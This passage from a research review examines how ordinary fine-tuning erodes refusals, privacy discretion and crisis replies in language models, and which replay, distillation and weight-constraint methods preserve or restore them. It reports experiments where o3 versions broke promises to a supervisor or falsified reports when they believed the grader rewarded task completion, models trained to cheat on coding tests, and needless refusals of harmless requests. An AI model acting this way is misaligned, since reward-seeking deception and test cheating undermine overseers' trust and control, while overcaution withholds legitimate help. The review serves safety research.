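A model that refuses less may no longer recognise harmful requests, or it may recognise them and answer anyway. In the first case the developer has to teach the model to recognise them again, while in the second the developer only has to get it to refuse them again.

To find out which had happened, Cao and colleagues applied the classifiers they had fitted to the original models at two positions in the input. One was the last token of the user's request. The other was the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. They measured how well harmful and harmless requests stayed apart after fine-tuning:

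d′ = (mean score on harmful requests − mean score on harmless requests) / spread of the scores

At the end of the request, every fine-tuned model kept between 97% and 113% of the original d′. At the end of the template, models whose refusal rate had fallen by at least ten points kept a median of 38% of it, compared with 87% for the others. The original cut-off now missed a median of 39% of harmful requests when applied at the end of the template, compared with at most 3% at the end of the request.

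The shift at the second position closely matched the model's behaviour. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the requests that a fine-tuned model went on to answer had moved to about 0.39, while those it still refused were at 0.62. In runs that ended with weaker refusals, most of the shift happened within the first 200 examples, by which point compliance had risen by 9 of its eventual 22 points.

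These results rule out forgetting as the main explanation, at least if forgetting means that a simple classifier can no longer tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They do not show that the model still uses this distinction. The classifiers also had an easy task, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and may have differed in style. On requests from other collections, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84% of the separation at the end of the request and 46% at the end of the template. The contrast is still clear, but recognition had partly weakened.

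Cao and colleagues also don't know whether the shift causes the loss of refusals. Fine-tuning disturbs this position in general. A classifier for whether a request was longer than average, which is irrelevant to refusal, also lost much of its accuracy there, though its losses tracked refusal less closely.

Guo and colleagues (September 2026) argue that fine-tuning breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing. They applied the model's output layer to the activations at each earlier layer, which shows roughly what the model would output if it stopped there. After fine-tuning, the signal for refusing had not completely disappeared and still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew earlier and ended up stronger.

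They then copied activations from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time. Copying the final layer restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing over complying. But a model computes its next token directly from the final layer's activations, so copying them almost guarantees the aligned model's first token. The weaker effect of copying earlier layers is more informative, and suggests that later layers contribute much of the change. The two studies differ on how late the change starts. Cao and colleagues saw models with and without weakened refusals diverge between 30% and 69% of the way through the network, well before the final layer.

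Guo and colleagues' third piece of evidence is that refusals had become more sensitive to small weight changes. In one part of the final layer, sensitivity rose 11.2-fold for refusals and about 1.2-fold for science questions. Some of that rise may result from the loss of refusals. Their measure uses the squared gradient of the refusal's log probability. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.01 when p is 0.99 and 0.8 when p is 0.2. The measure therefore tends to grow whenever a model stops refusing, whatever the reason. This cannot fully explain the results, because sensitivity fell in the middle layers during the same training.

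The speed of recovery is better evidence for disconnection. Ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0% after the model had trained on 100 harmless examples, and 50 safety examples were enough after 5,000 harmless ones. Ten examples could hardly teach a model from scratch which requests are harmful. A rate of 0% could also mean that the model now refuses too much, although its scores on ordinary benchmarks mostly held up. Guo and colleagues also reduced harmful answers by forcing replies to start with words such as "I'm sorry", but that opening might make the model refuse harmless requests too.

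For openly harmful requests, most of the evidence favours disconnection. The crisis reply depends on a subtler cue, and neither study tested a cue like that.

### What makes the loss worse

Researchers have proposed several reasons why some harmless data do more damage than others. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data, and drift of the weights out of a "safe basin" where aligned behaviour is stable.

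Guo and colleagues tested whether training on data that interfere less with safety would prevent the loss. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those of harmful training data, and trained on the 100 least similar. In the Llama model with 256 extra safety examples, the attack success rate rose to 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. A second ranking method gave 61.8%. But for a model trained on 10,000 safety examples, the second method's selection did more damage than random data, at 70.6% against 63.4%. Similarity to harmful data therefore makes the loss worse, but most of the loss remains even when such data are avoided.

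Similarity in form between the training data and harmful requests may matter as much as similarity in subject. Many Alpaca instructions are short commands, as are many harmful test requests, while school maths problems look different. Code-Alpaca weakened refusals in most models even though its subject is programming. An effect of form would fit the gradient formula, but Cao and colleagues did not test for one, and it doesn't explain OLMo's losses after training on maths.

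The chat template may matter here too, as it did when Budathoki and colleagues distilled students on harmless instructions. Every example teaches the model how to begin an answer after the template's last token, which is where Cao and colleagues found the change. But they used the template in every run, so they could not measure its effect on ordinary fine-tuning.

A higher learning rate makes each update larger, along with its side effects. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes much of the loss to aggressive training settings. They used a learning rate of 0.00005 for full fine-tuning, and Cao and colleagues used 0.00002, but the two studies also used different models, tests and numbers of passes over the data. Neither study varied the learning rate alone, so their results do not show which rate would be safe.

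Models can also stop following a kind of instruction when every training example gives the same version of it. In 2026, researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on ordinary questions, each tagged with an instruction to answer in English. The original models obeyed both English and Spanish tags, but the fine-tuned models answered in English even when given a Spanish tag. Models fine-tuned with a mix of English, French and German tags still obeyed a Spanish tag, although their training data didn't contain one either.

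When the training data contains only one tag, "always answer in English" and "follow the tag" fit it equally well, whereas varied tags rule out "always answer in English". Equal fit does not explain why a model would adopt the simpler rule. Weight decay could, since it removed an unused behaviour in the two-weight model, but it does not explain why the models kept most of their other unused abilities. The effect also varied with the training setup. Training only on Spanish tags did not make a model ignore English ones, and higher learning rates tended to make models more likely to stop following the tags.

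The company could easily create the same situation by accident. Its system prompt might tell the assistant to give a crisis line number if a customer seems suicidal, and otherwise to deal with the account. If the training data pairs that prompt with thousands of billing conversations and no crises, the assistant could ignore the crisis instruction in every example and still respond correctly. The rule would then be less of a safeguard than it appears.

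### Losing discretion without losing refusals

Refusal tests can miss the loss of other behaviour. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) studied whether fine-tuned models still withhold personal information when they should. Their main test has 493 scenarios in which an assistant has access to private details and should share only what is appropriate. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on 3,000 examples from each of several ordinary datasets. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the original model, so a fall from 90% correct to 72% would count as −20%.

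| Training data | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional conversations | −20.4% | −24.3% |
| The same, with users' demographic details added | −22.1% | −33.3% |
| Customer support | −18.9% | −17.1% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −18.8% | −20.2% |

Training on school maths problems had almost no effect. After training on emotional conversations or customer support, the models' results on a test of harmful agent tasks changed by at most 2%, and their common-sense reasoning stayed the same or improved. A developer who checked only safety and general ability would have approved these models. The customer support result matters most to the broadband company, because its assistant can see addresses, payments and complaints.

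To find the cause, Goel and colleagues wrote two sets of replies to the same 3,000 office tasks. Both sets completed the tasks equally well, but in the first the assistant asked before looking through emails, files or logs, while in the second it decided for itself what to use. The second set contained no privacy violations, since an office assistant may reasonably have permission to look through these. Yet models trained on it lost 70.2% of their accuracy on average, and GPT-4o mini lost 98.1%. Models trained on the first set lost less than 1.5%.

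The damaging data not only left out discretion but also rewarded using information freely in a setting where that was acceptable, and the models then did the same in settings where it wasn't. Examples in the prompt did not have this effect, even with 256 of them, so the effect seems to require a change to the weights.

Goel and colleagues also looked inside a Llama model trained on the freer replies. In its last layers, the direction separating discreet from indiscreet answers moved away from the original, and in the final layer it partly reversed (cosine similarity −0.75). The equivalent direction for common-sense questions hardly changed. The researchers conclude that training overwrote the model's privacy norms. But their measurement compares answers, so it doesn't show whether the model still recognises situations that call for discretion. The model could still recognise them but no longer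 act on that recognition, as with refusals.

In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found a similar effect with data that are appropriate in their own setting. They fine-tuned four small models on 1,000 examples about choosing animals by sex for breeding, which is normal in farming. The rate of misaligned answers to questions about equal treatment of men and women rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Training on advice to keep and share research data raised the rate of misaligned answers about app users' privacy from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%.

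Most of the damage stayed in the matching subject, and three general tests showed little change. Bakman and colleagues attribute this to how the original models represented the questions. Questions about breeding and questions about workplaces had similar structures and activations, so fine-tuning moved both in the same direction. The researchers had designed the datasets to match in this way, which probably made the effect larger than usual. Rewording the privacy questions reduced the effect but did not remove it.

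The company's data may contain habits of this kind. Support staff learn to deal with the account problem first and close the conversation quickly, which is good service for a disputed bill but bad practice when a message about one also hints at suicide.

### Supervised training compared with reinforcement learning

The experiments on refusals, discretion and context all used supervised fine-tuning. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that reinforcement learning is safer than supervised fine-tuning when a program can check the answers, as it can for maths and code. In their tests, models trained this way kept or improved their safety, while supervised fine-tuning weakened it.

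Their theory starts from the usual objective, which rewards correct answers and uses a KL divergence penalty of strength β to keep the model close to its starting point. For any prompt, the best policy gives each kind of reply r the probability

p(r) = p₀(r) · exp(g(r) / β) / Z

where p₀(r) is its original probability, g(r) is its chance of earning the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If w(r) = exp(g(r) / β) and s(r) is the chance that the reply is safe, then the change in safety is

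Cov(s, w) / E[w]

with both terms calculated under the original model. When safe and unsafe replies earn rewards equally often, the covariance is zero and safety does not change.

For example, suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and β is 0.5. If refusing and complying both get a reward of 0, the model still refuses 90% of the time after training. If complying always gets a reward of 1 and refusing gets 0, the weight on complying is multiplied by e², or about 7.4, and refusals fall to 55%.

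The formula treats each prompt separately, though. A maths run contains no harmful requests, so it never computes a reward or penalty for them. The effect on refusals therefore depends on the weights the model uses for both harmful requests and maths problems, which the formula leaves out.

The choice of training data might explain much of the apparent advantage of reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues trained their own models on GSM8K but compared them with two published supervised models, which other groups had trained on different data. Cao and colleagues found that even supervised training on GSM8K left refusals almost unchanged in seven of eight models. Three of the six reinforcement-learning models also started from versions without instruction tuning, which probably refused less to begin with.

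Reinforcement learning may still do less damage, because the model trains on its own text and so its updates start from answers it already gives. In the experiments with tags and similar instructions, supervised training on another model's answers caused disobedience more often than reinforcement learning did, though reinforcement learning also caused it in some cases.

Reinforcement learning can also change why a model behaves a certain way without changing the behaviour. A model may keep a promise because its developers want honesty, or because it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward honesty. Both motives produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

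To separate them, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They fine-tuned the other on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish a coding task.

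They applied this test to an early and a late version from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3, which included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version could be more honest than the early one or far less honest, depending on what it believed the grader wanted. Without any documents, it broke the promise about as often as when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

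Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, in four versions from the same run. Across 14 kinds of coding task, later versions followed the grader more often when its preference conflicted with those of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with a fictional European law. Choices changed much less across versions when two of those three conflicted with each other, so the later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on short programming problems and on the promise task but uncertain on two other main tests, one of which used more realistic programming exercises.

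These results all come from a single run of one model family, and training on invented documents could have its own side effects. Two models that another group trained to cheat on coding tests provide some independent support. In gpt-oss-120b, the grader's preference shifted the choice between two ways of writing a loop by an average of 33 points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. In Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

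If the broadband company used reinforcement learning with a grader that scored only whether the billing problem was solved, its assistant might similarly learn to keep giving the crisis reply in conversations that look like a safety test, but stop giving it in conversations that look like they will be scored on billing.

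## Protecting the property during further training, and restoring it afterwards

The broadband company still has a copy of its assistant from before the fine-tuning, and most remedies use that copy. They differ in what else they need. Some need examples of the behaviour, others need only unrelated text, and some seem to need nothing beyond the new task's data.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, compared several remedies on one model, the pretrained Llama-2-7B. They first trained it to refuse 5,000 harmful requests and answer 5,000 harmless look-alikes, then fine-tuned it on either 5,000 maths problems or 10,000 programming tasks. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and the share of test problems solved after this fine-tuning.

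| Remedy | Safety examples needed | ASR after maths | Maths solved | ASR after code | Code solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Replay with stored logits | During training | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Gradient projection | During training | 0.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Learning without Forgetting | None | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Weight penalties | Before training | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

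Training on maths did far more damage here than in most of Cao and colleagues' models, probably because this model learned to refuse in one short round of training. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that how a model first learns to refuse affects how long its refusals last over 10,000 harmless instructions.

### Replaying examples of the property

*Replay* means mixing stored examples of the old behaviour into the new data. Alssum and colleagues stored one safety example for every 20 task examples, or 250 for maths. In a harder test, where a tenth of the new data was harmful, cutting the store from 250 examples to 50 raised the attack success rate only from 2.3% to 3.5%. *GR-SAP* (2026) uses a larger share, 10% of the training data. It draws half of the replayed examples from difficult cases, because a random draw would contain few of them.

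A developer can train the model on the refusal in a stored example, or train it to match the logits that the original model computed for that example. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, tested each method separately. They trained adapters on code, German summaries and science questions in turn, with 5,000 examples of each. Each task's training data also included the same 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with answers. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests and how often they refused a separate set of harmless look-alikes, averaged over three task orders.

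| Version | Mistral-7B: harmful, complied | Mistral-7B: harmless, refused | Llama-3-8B: harmful, complied | Llama-3-8B: harmless, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No replay | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Trained on stored answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matched original logits | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

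Matching the logits kept both models close to their original behaviour, including Mistral's tendency to comply with about half of the harmful requests. Training on the stored answers made Mistral much more cautious. If the company is happy with its assistant's crisis reply, it should match the logits. Training on written replies makes more sense when the original behaviour wasn't good enough.

The models' scores on the three tasks were similar in every version, so the extra refusals could not be detected from them. When 50% of the stored examples were harmless, rather than 30%, Mistral's refusal rate on harmless prompts was 11 to 15 percentage points lower, and its compliance rate on harmful prompts was 1 to 6 points higher.

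*Dynamic Proxy-Mixing* (2026) combines the two errors in one score:

S = refusal rate on harmful requests − γ · refusal rate on harmless ones

where γ is the cost of a needless refusal. If we count every harmful request that Mistral did not comply with as refused, γ = 1 gives 34.9 for the original, 32.6 after training on stored answers and 35.2 after matching logits. With γ = 0.5, the scores are 41.4, 65.8 and 44.3. The choice of γ therefore decides which method looks best, and the company should settle it before seeing any results.

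If the company fine-tunes on 5,000 conversations and adds 5% more, it can include 250 crisis messages, whereas a random sample of 250 would contain 0.1 on average. It should also add harmless look-alikes such as "this queue is killing me", or the assistant may start offering crisis lines to people who are just annoyed.

Replay reliably protects only the kinds of behaviour its examples cover. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that it also worked on harmful requests from other collections. Mistral complied with 0.7–8.3% of these with both kinds of replay, compared with 66.3–75.8% without replay. But those collections also test refusals. Goel and colleagues found that a model can lose its discretion with personal data while its results on harmful tasks hardly change. Replaying crisis messages and harmful requests doesn't directly train an assistant to withhold a customer's new address from a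 former partner, so that behaviour benefits only if it happens to depend on the same weights.

Another option is to replay general text, which need not slow down learning. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), mixing web text into the training was as effective as having 1.87 times as much instruction data, 1.49 times as much maths or 1.09 times as much code. But web text seldom shows an assistant how to answer a customer in crisis, so to preserve that reply with unrelated text, the company also has to use the old model's answers.

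### Holding the old model's answers fixed on unrelated prompts

In 1995, Anthony Robins proposed *pseudo-rehearsal* for networks whose original training data are no longer available. The developer feeds random inputs to the old network, records its outputs, and mixes these pairs into the new training data. Zhizhong Li and Derek Hoiem's *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) uses the new task's inputs instead. Before training, the developer records what the old model predicts on them, and then penalises the new model for moving away from those predictions. For a language model, both ideas lead to a loss of the form

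L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · average over x of D(p_old(·|x) ‖ p_θ(·|x))

Here θ is the new model's weights, x ranges over the chosen prompts, D is the KL divergence, and λ sets how strongly the old answers count. The old model supplies the answers, so nobody has to write them.

The two-weight model shows when this can protect a rare behaviour. Training it to score −1 on the ordinary input (1, 0) moved its weights from (0, 1) to (−1, 1). This cut its score on the rare input r = (0.6, 0.8) from 0.8 to 0.2, below the 0.5 required for the behaviour.

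We can now add an unrelated prompt b on which the model must keep its old score. If b = (0.8, 0.6), which is close to r, training ends at about (−1, 2.33) and the score on r is 1.27, so the model keeps the behaviour. If b = (0.8, −0.6), training ends at about (−1, −0.33) and the score on r is −0.87, which is worse than it would be without b.

The score on r is certain to stay the same only if r is a weighted sum of the prompts whose answers are held fixed. Holding the answers to a few prompts fixed can therefore help or hurt, but r is more likely to be a weighted sum of the prompts in a large and varied set. Golowich and colleagues found that a model's answers to one prompt can often be rebuilt from its answers to others, which gives some hope that holding the answers to ordinary prompts fixed could preserve refusals.

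If the held prompts are the new task's own inputs, the two parts of the loss conflict. When both parts use squared error and count equally, the two-weight model settles at −0.5 on the ordinary input and 0.5 on r. It has learned half of the task and is exactly at the threshold for the behaviour.

Another weakness of KL divergence on harmless prompts is that it gives little weight to changes in very unlikely tokens. Suppose that after a billing question, the old model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of one in a million, and training cuts this to one in a billion. The KL divergence rises by only about 0.000006, but the token's logit has fallen by 6.9 relative to the others. If the same drop carried over to harmful requests, a refusal probability of 98% there would fall to about 5%. Matching logits or internal activations would penalise the change much more.

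The most direct evidence comes from Alssum and colleagues. Their version of Learning without Forgetting matches the original model's last hidden state, the activations from which it computes the logits. They matched it only on the task's inputs, which for maths contained no harmful requests, yet the attack success rate after maths training was 2.7% instead of 66.0%. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the method also produced fewer needless refusals than replay (3.0% compared with 14.4%).

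With a tenth of the data harmful, the reported attack success rates are identical to those for clean data on all three tasks. That is an unlikely coincidence, so one set may be wrong. With a fifth of the data harmful, the attack success rate after training on maths jumped to 55.6%. The method also held back learning in Mistral-7B, which solved 36.6% of maths problems, compared with 49.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the protection may therefore come from learning less of the new task. The tests measured only refusals of harmful requests, so they provide little evidence about whether the method would protect replies that depend on a subtle hint.

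Developers also use this loss in the opposite situation, to keep ordinary answers stable while they train a model on harmful requests. In Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), the model writes replies to harmless prompts and a frozen copy of it scores them. In *Safety for Whom?*, a Qwen model trained only on refusals went from refusing 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts to refusing 74%. Versions that also matched the old model's probabilities on harmless prompts refused 15.2% when the answers came from an outside dataset and 5.2% when the model wrote them itself. The versions also differed in how the researchers produced the refusals, so the matching may not explain the whole drop from 74%. Still, the company would do well to use its assistant's own answers for the matching.

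### Methods that seem to need no extra data

Several methods constrain the model's weights or activations instead of its answers. Most still need examples of the property, because a developer must identify which weights or activations matter for it.

The best-known is elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues published in 2017. Its loss is

L(θ) = L_task(θ) + (λ/2) Σ_i F_i (θ_i − θ_i^old)²

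where F_i estimates how much the old behaviour depends on weight i. The developer calculates F_i from squared gradients on examples of that behaviour. After that, the examples can go, but if they were all billing messages, the penalty protects the weights that matter for billing. F_i also tends to be small for answers the model is sure of, since confident answers have small gradients.

This was the weakest method in Alssum and colleagues' comparison. It left the attack success rate at 44.8% after training on maths, and it more than halved the number of problems solved after training on programming. The two-weight model may explain why. To learn the task fully and still score 0.8 on r, the model would have to end at (−1, 1.75), with the second weight rising to make up for the fall in the first. But the penalty treats each weight separately and discourages that rise too, so it can protect the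 behaviour only by limiting how well the model learns the task.

Gradient projection avoids this problem. In the version that Alssum and colleagues tested, the developer calculates the task gradient g and the gradient s of the loss on stored safety examples at each step. If the two conflict, meaning that g · s is negative, the developer replaces g with

g − [(g · s) / (s · s)] s

which removes the conflicting part. The two-weight model then does reach (−1, 1.75). Projection worked almost as well as replay on harmless data, but when a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the attack success rate was 16.6%, compared with 2.3% for replay.

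In *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use projection to protect general abilities during safety training, and they too need a small dataset for each ability. They point out that the calculation is a first-order approximation that holds only for small steps, so they recompute the protected directions during training. Removing direct conflict may also not be enough, since Guo and colleagues saw refusals weaken even after training on the harmless examples that conflicted least with safety.

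Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, protect activations. They freeze the model and train small edits to its hidden states. Before training, they find a few directions in the activations that govern refusal. During training, they penalise the part of each edit that lies along those directions:

L = L_task + λ · average of ‖P(h_edited − h)‖²

where h is a hidden state and P keeps only the part along the refusal directions. The training itself uses only the new task's data. But the usual way to find the directions is to compare activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so the method needs safety data before it starts.

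After ordinary adapter training on maths, medical questions or general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 35–37% of requests in one set of harmful prompts. With RefusalGuard it complied with 3.5–4.8%, and its accuracy on the new task was only about two points lower. Much of the difference came from the penalty. In a separate test, the same kind of edits raised the attack success rate from 7% to 41% without the penalty, but only to 12% with λ = 0.1. Cao and colleagues saw almost no loss of refusal in the same model after training on maths or medical questions, so Asif and Amiri's training was probably harsher, and RefusalGuard would have less loss to prevent in a gentler run.

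Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's measurements also show that keeping the refusal direction does not guarantee the same behaviour. The Mistral version trained with both kinds of replay kept a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original direction, yet its compliance fell from 52.1% to 7.1%. Removing the direction eliminated 71% of refusals in the Llama version that matched logits, but only 6% in the version trained on the stored answers, which had apparently come to refuse through some other mechanism.

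The method that comes closest to needing no examples is Pogoncheff and Beyeler's *BIRD* (2025). It compares how a teacher and a student organise the same batch of inputs. If two pictures produce similar activations in the teacher, they should also produce similar activations in the student. The loss is

α · L_task + (1 − α) · (1 − CKA)

where CKA (centred kernel alignment) is 1 when the two patterns of similarity match. The teacher and student can differ in size, design and task.

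In the main experiment, the teachers had learned to classify blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged pictures, while the students saw only clean pictures from a harder dataset. When the teachers had trained on 10 classes and the students on 100, the students' average accuracy over clean and damaged pictures rose by 4.5 points. This closed 32.6% of the gap to students trained directly on damaged pictures, while Learning without Forgetting closed 16.2%.

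The students therefore gained a property that their own data never exercised. But the developer has to choose which layers to match, partly by how well each layer supports the property, and measuring that presumably takes examples. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper adds a result for language models, in which Pogoncheff and Beyeler improved safety by combining BIRD with preference training. Preference training for safety normally uses safety data, so this result does not show that matching structure on harmless text preserves refusals.

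### Choosing a training method that moves the model less

The company can also choose a training method that disturbs old behaviour less. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on maths, chemistry questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They used both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings. At the same score on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved old abilities better. For the Qwen model, these included general knowledge, following instructions and programming.

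They then looked for a measurement that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model on the new task's inputs. A curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models. In a small image network it explained 96%, while the size of the change in the weights explained 34–58%, depending on how they measured it. Because the divergence is measured on the new task's inputs, the company can calculate it from billing messages alone.

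Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model's divergence from its earlier version small because the model learns from its own answers. Suppose an assistant answers a billing question correctly in its usual style 60% of the time, correctly in another style 10% of the time, and wrongly 30% of the time. If training keeps only its correct answers, the shares of the two styles become 86% and 14%, and the new model's divergence from the old one is ln(1/0.7) ≈ 0.36. Training it instead only on correct examples in the other style would also make it always right, but the divergence would be ln(1/0.1) ≈ 2.3.

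The choice of training answers seems to matter more than the training algorithm. The image network had to say whether a digit was odd or even, and any digit of the right parity counted as correct. Shenfeld and colleagues could therefore work out which correct labels were closest to what the network already predicted. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In the chemistry task, training only on the model's own correct answers worked about as well as full reinforcement learning. So the company could have its assistant write several replies to each billing message and fine-tune it on the correct ones.

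Later work has weakened the rule. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, but the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. In some comparisons, models that diverged more did not forget more. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained with reinforcement learning forgot less of its earlier task than the supervised one, even though it had diverged further.

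Shenfeld and colleagues did not measure refusals, and a single divergence figure for the new task cannot show which old behaviour has got worse. A small divergence on billing messages is a good sign, but the company still has to test the crisis reply.

### Restoring lost behaviour

If the behaviour has already weakened, the company can use the old assistant as a teacher. Thinking Machines Lab tried this in 2025 after training Qwen3-8B on internal company documents. Training on the documents alone cut the model's score for following instructions from 85% to 45%. With 30% general chat data mixed in, the score fell only to 79%. On-policy distillation from the original model, using general chat prompts, then raised that score to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%.

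In 2026, other researchers found an even simpler repair. They fine-tuned several models on another model's answers to ordinary chat prompts, and some became much worse at difficult maths, even when the other model was stronger. They then trained each affected model a little on answers it had given to ordinary prompts before the fine-tuning. This usually restored the ability quickly, although the prompts were unrelated to the maths tests.

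The researchers think the models had picked up an unfamiliar style of reasoning but had not lost the ability itself. In one experiment they marked half of the training examples "mode A" and half "mode B", and used the other model's answers only in mode B. The fine-tuned model did badly at maths in mode B but as well as before in mode A. Recovery was not always complete. After they fine-tuned all the weights of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, retraining it on its old answers restored only part of its performance.

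Neither repair has been shown to work for safety behaviour, since one experiment measured instruction-following and the other mainly maths, but there is some reason to expect that they would. Askin and colleagues restored safe behaviour in misaligned students by distilling from an aligned teacher on harmless everyday prompts, and Guo and colleagues restored refusals in their models with ten safety examples. Training on the assistant's old answers to ordinary messages would also retrain the last token of the chat template, which might reverse some of the change Cao and colleagues found there.

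The company can write crisis messages instead of relying on ordinary ones, and have the old assistant supply the replies. If it uses on-policy distillation, it should train the new assistant to match the old one's probabilities for all possible next tokens, because scoring only the tokens that the new assistant writes would do little to bring back a reply it has stopped giving. The company should leave questions about the new billing system out of this step, because the old assistant doesn't know the answers.

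## Training the property in so that it lasts

Replay, fixed answers and repairs all depend on whoever does the later training. If the broadband company licenses its assistant to a partner that fine-tunes it on the partner's own conversations, the partner may use none of these methods. The company would then want a crisis reply that survives the fine-tuning without them.

Tying the crisis reply to a disposition that shows in many situations might help it last. Suppose the assistant offers crisis help because it generally pays attention to how customers are coping. The same habit would lead it to suggest a payment plan to someone who has lost a job. Training on ordinary conversations that exercise the disposition would then maintain it. But if the partner's staff write brisk replies that ignore everything except the bill, training on those replies could weaken the disposition, and the crisis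 reply with it.

The two-weight model shows both effects. Let the ordinary input be (1, 0) again. If the rare input is (0, 1), which shares nothing with the ordinary one, weights of (0, 0.8) give it a score of 0.8. Ordinary data never affect this score, so weight decay gradually shrinks it. If the rare input is instead (1, 0.1), almost the same as the ordinary one, weights of (0.8, 0) also give it 0.8. As long as the target for the ordinary input stays at 0.8, training on it undoes the decay at each step and the behaviour survives. If new data change that target to −1, the rare score falls to −1 as well, so the overlap protects the behaviour only when later data have targets consistent with it.

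### Adding good examples to pretraining

Pretraining is the earliest stage at which developers can build in a property. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. For one model, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the total. In each document, an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to hide something from its developers, and takes the right action. The documents are written in formats such as research papers, news articles and film plots, and they explain why the AI rejected the alternative.

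The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned action to choose from. For 2,671 of them, the added documents described similar situations. On these questions, the model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On the other questions, which had no matching documents, the figures were 6% and 40%. Removing most text about AI from the training data helped less, with rates of 31% on the first set of questions and 22% on the second.

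All the models then received the same assistant training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. When a system prompt told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, and the ordinary model did so 34% of the time. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of base training worked almost as well, with a final rate two points higher. The documents lowered the finished models' average score across seven tests of general ability by two to four points.

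Tice and colleagues next trained the finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, neither of which involves decisions about deception or shutdown. The models' rates of misaligned choices hardly changed.

This result is encouraging, but the test was mild. The models without the added documents also kept the level they had reached after assistant training, so the documents had no loss to prevent. The models had already trained on the multiple-choice data at least once, and training on text that a model already predicts well changes it little. Practice with multiple-choice questions may also have helped the models on the test, which used the same format. Cao and colleagues found that training on general instructions weakened refusals far more than training on exam questions did, so general instructions would have been a harder test.

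The documents also don't seem to have created a broad disposition. They barely changed the models' scores for traits such as conscientiousness and agreeableness, and stories about kind AI characters in less dramatic settings were much less effective than the targeted documents. The documents didn't protect against harmful data either. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless sports advice, all the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, and no version was consistently more resistant.

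### When the later data disagree

Most later experiments add such documents in *midtraining*, a stage between pretraining and assistant training. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used an invented world in which a model assigns trading crews to voyages. The model can follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, or choose the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter. After general assistant training, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest.

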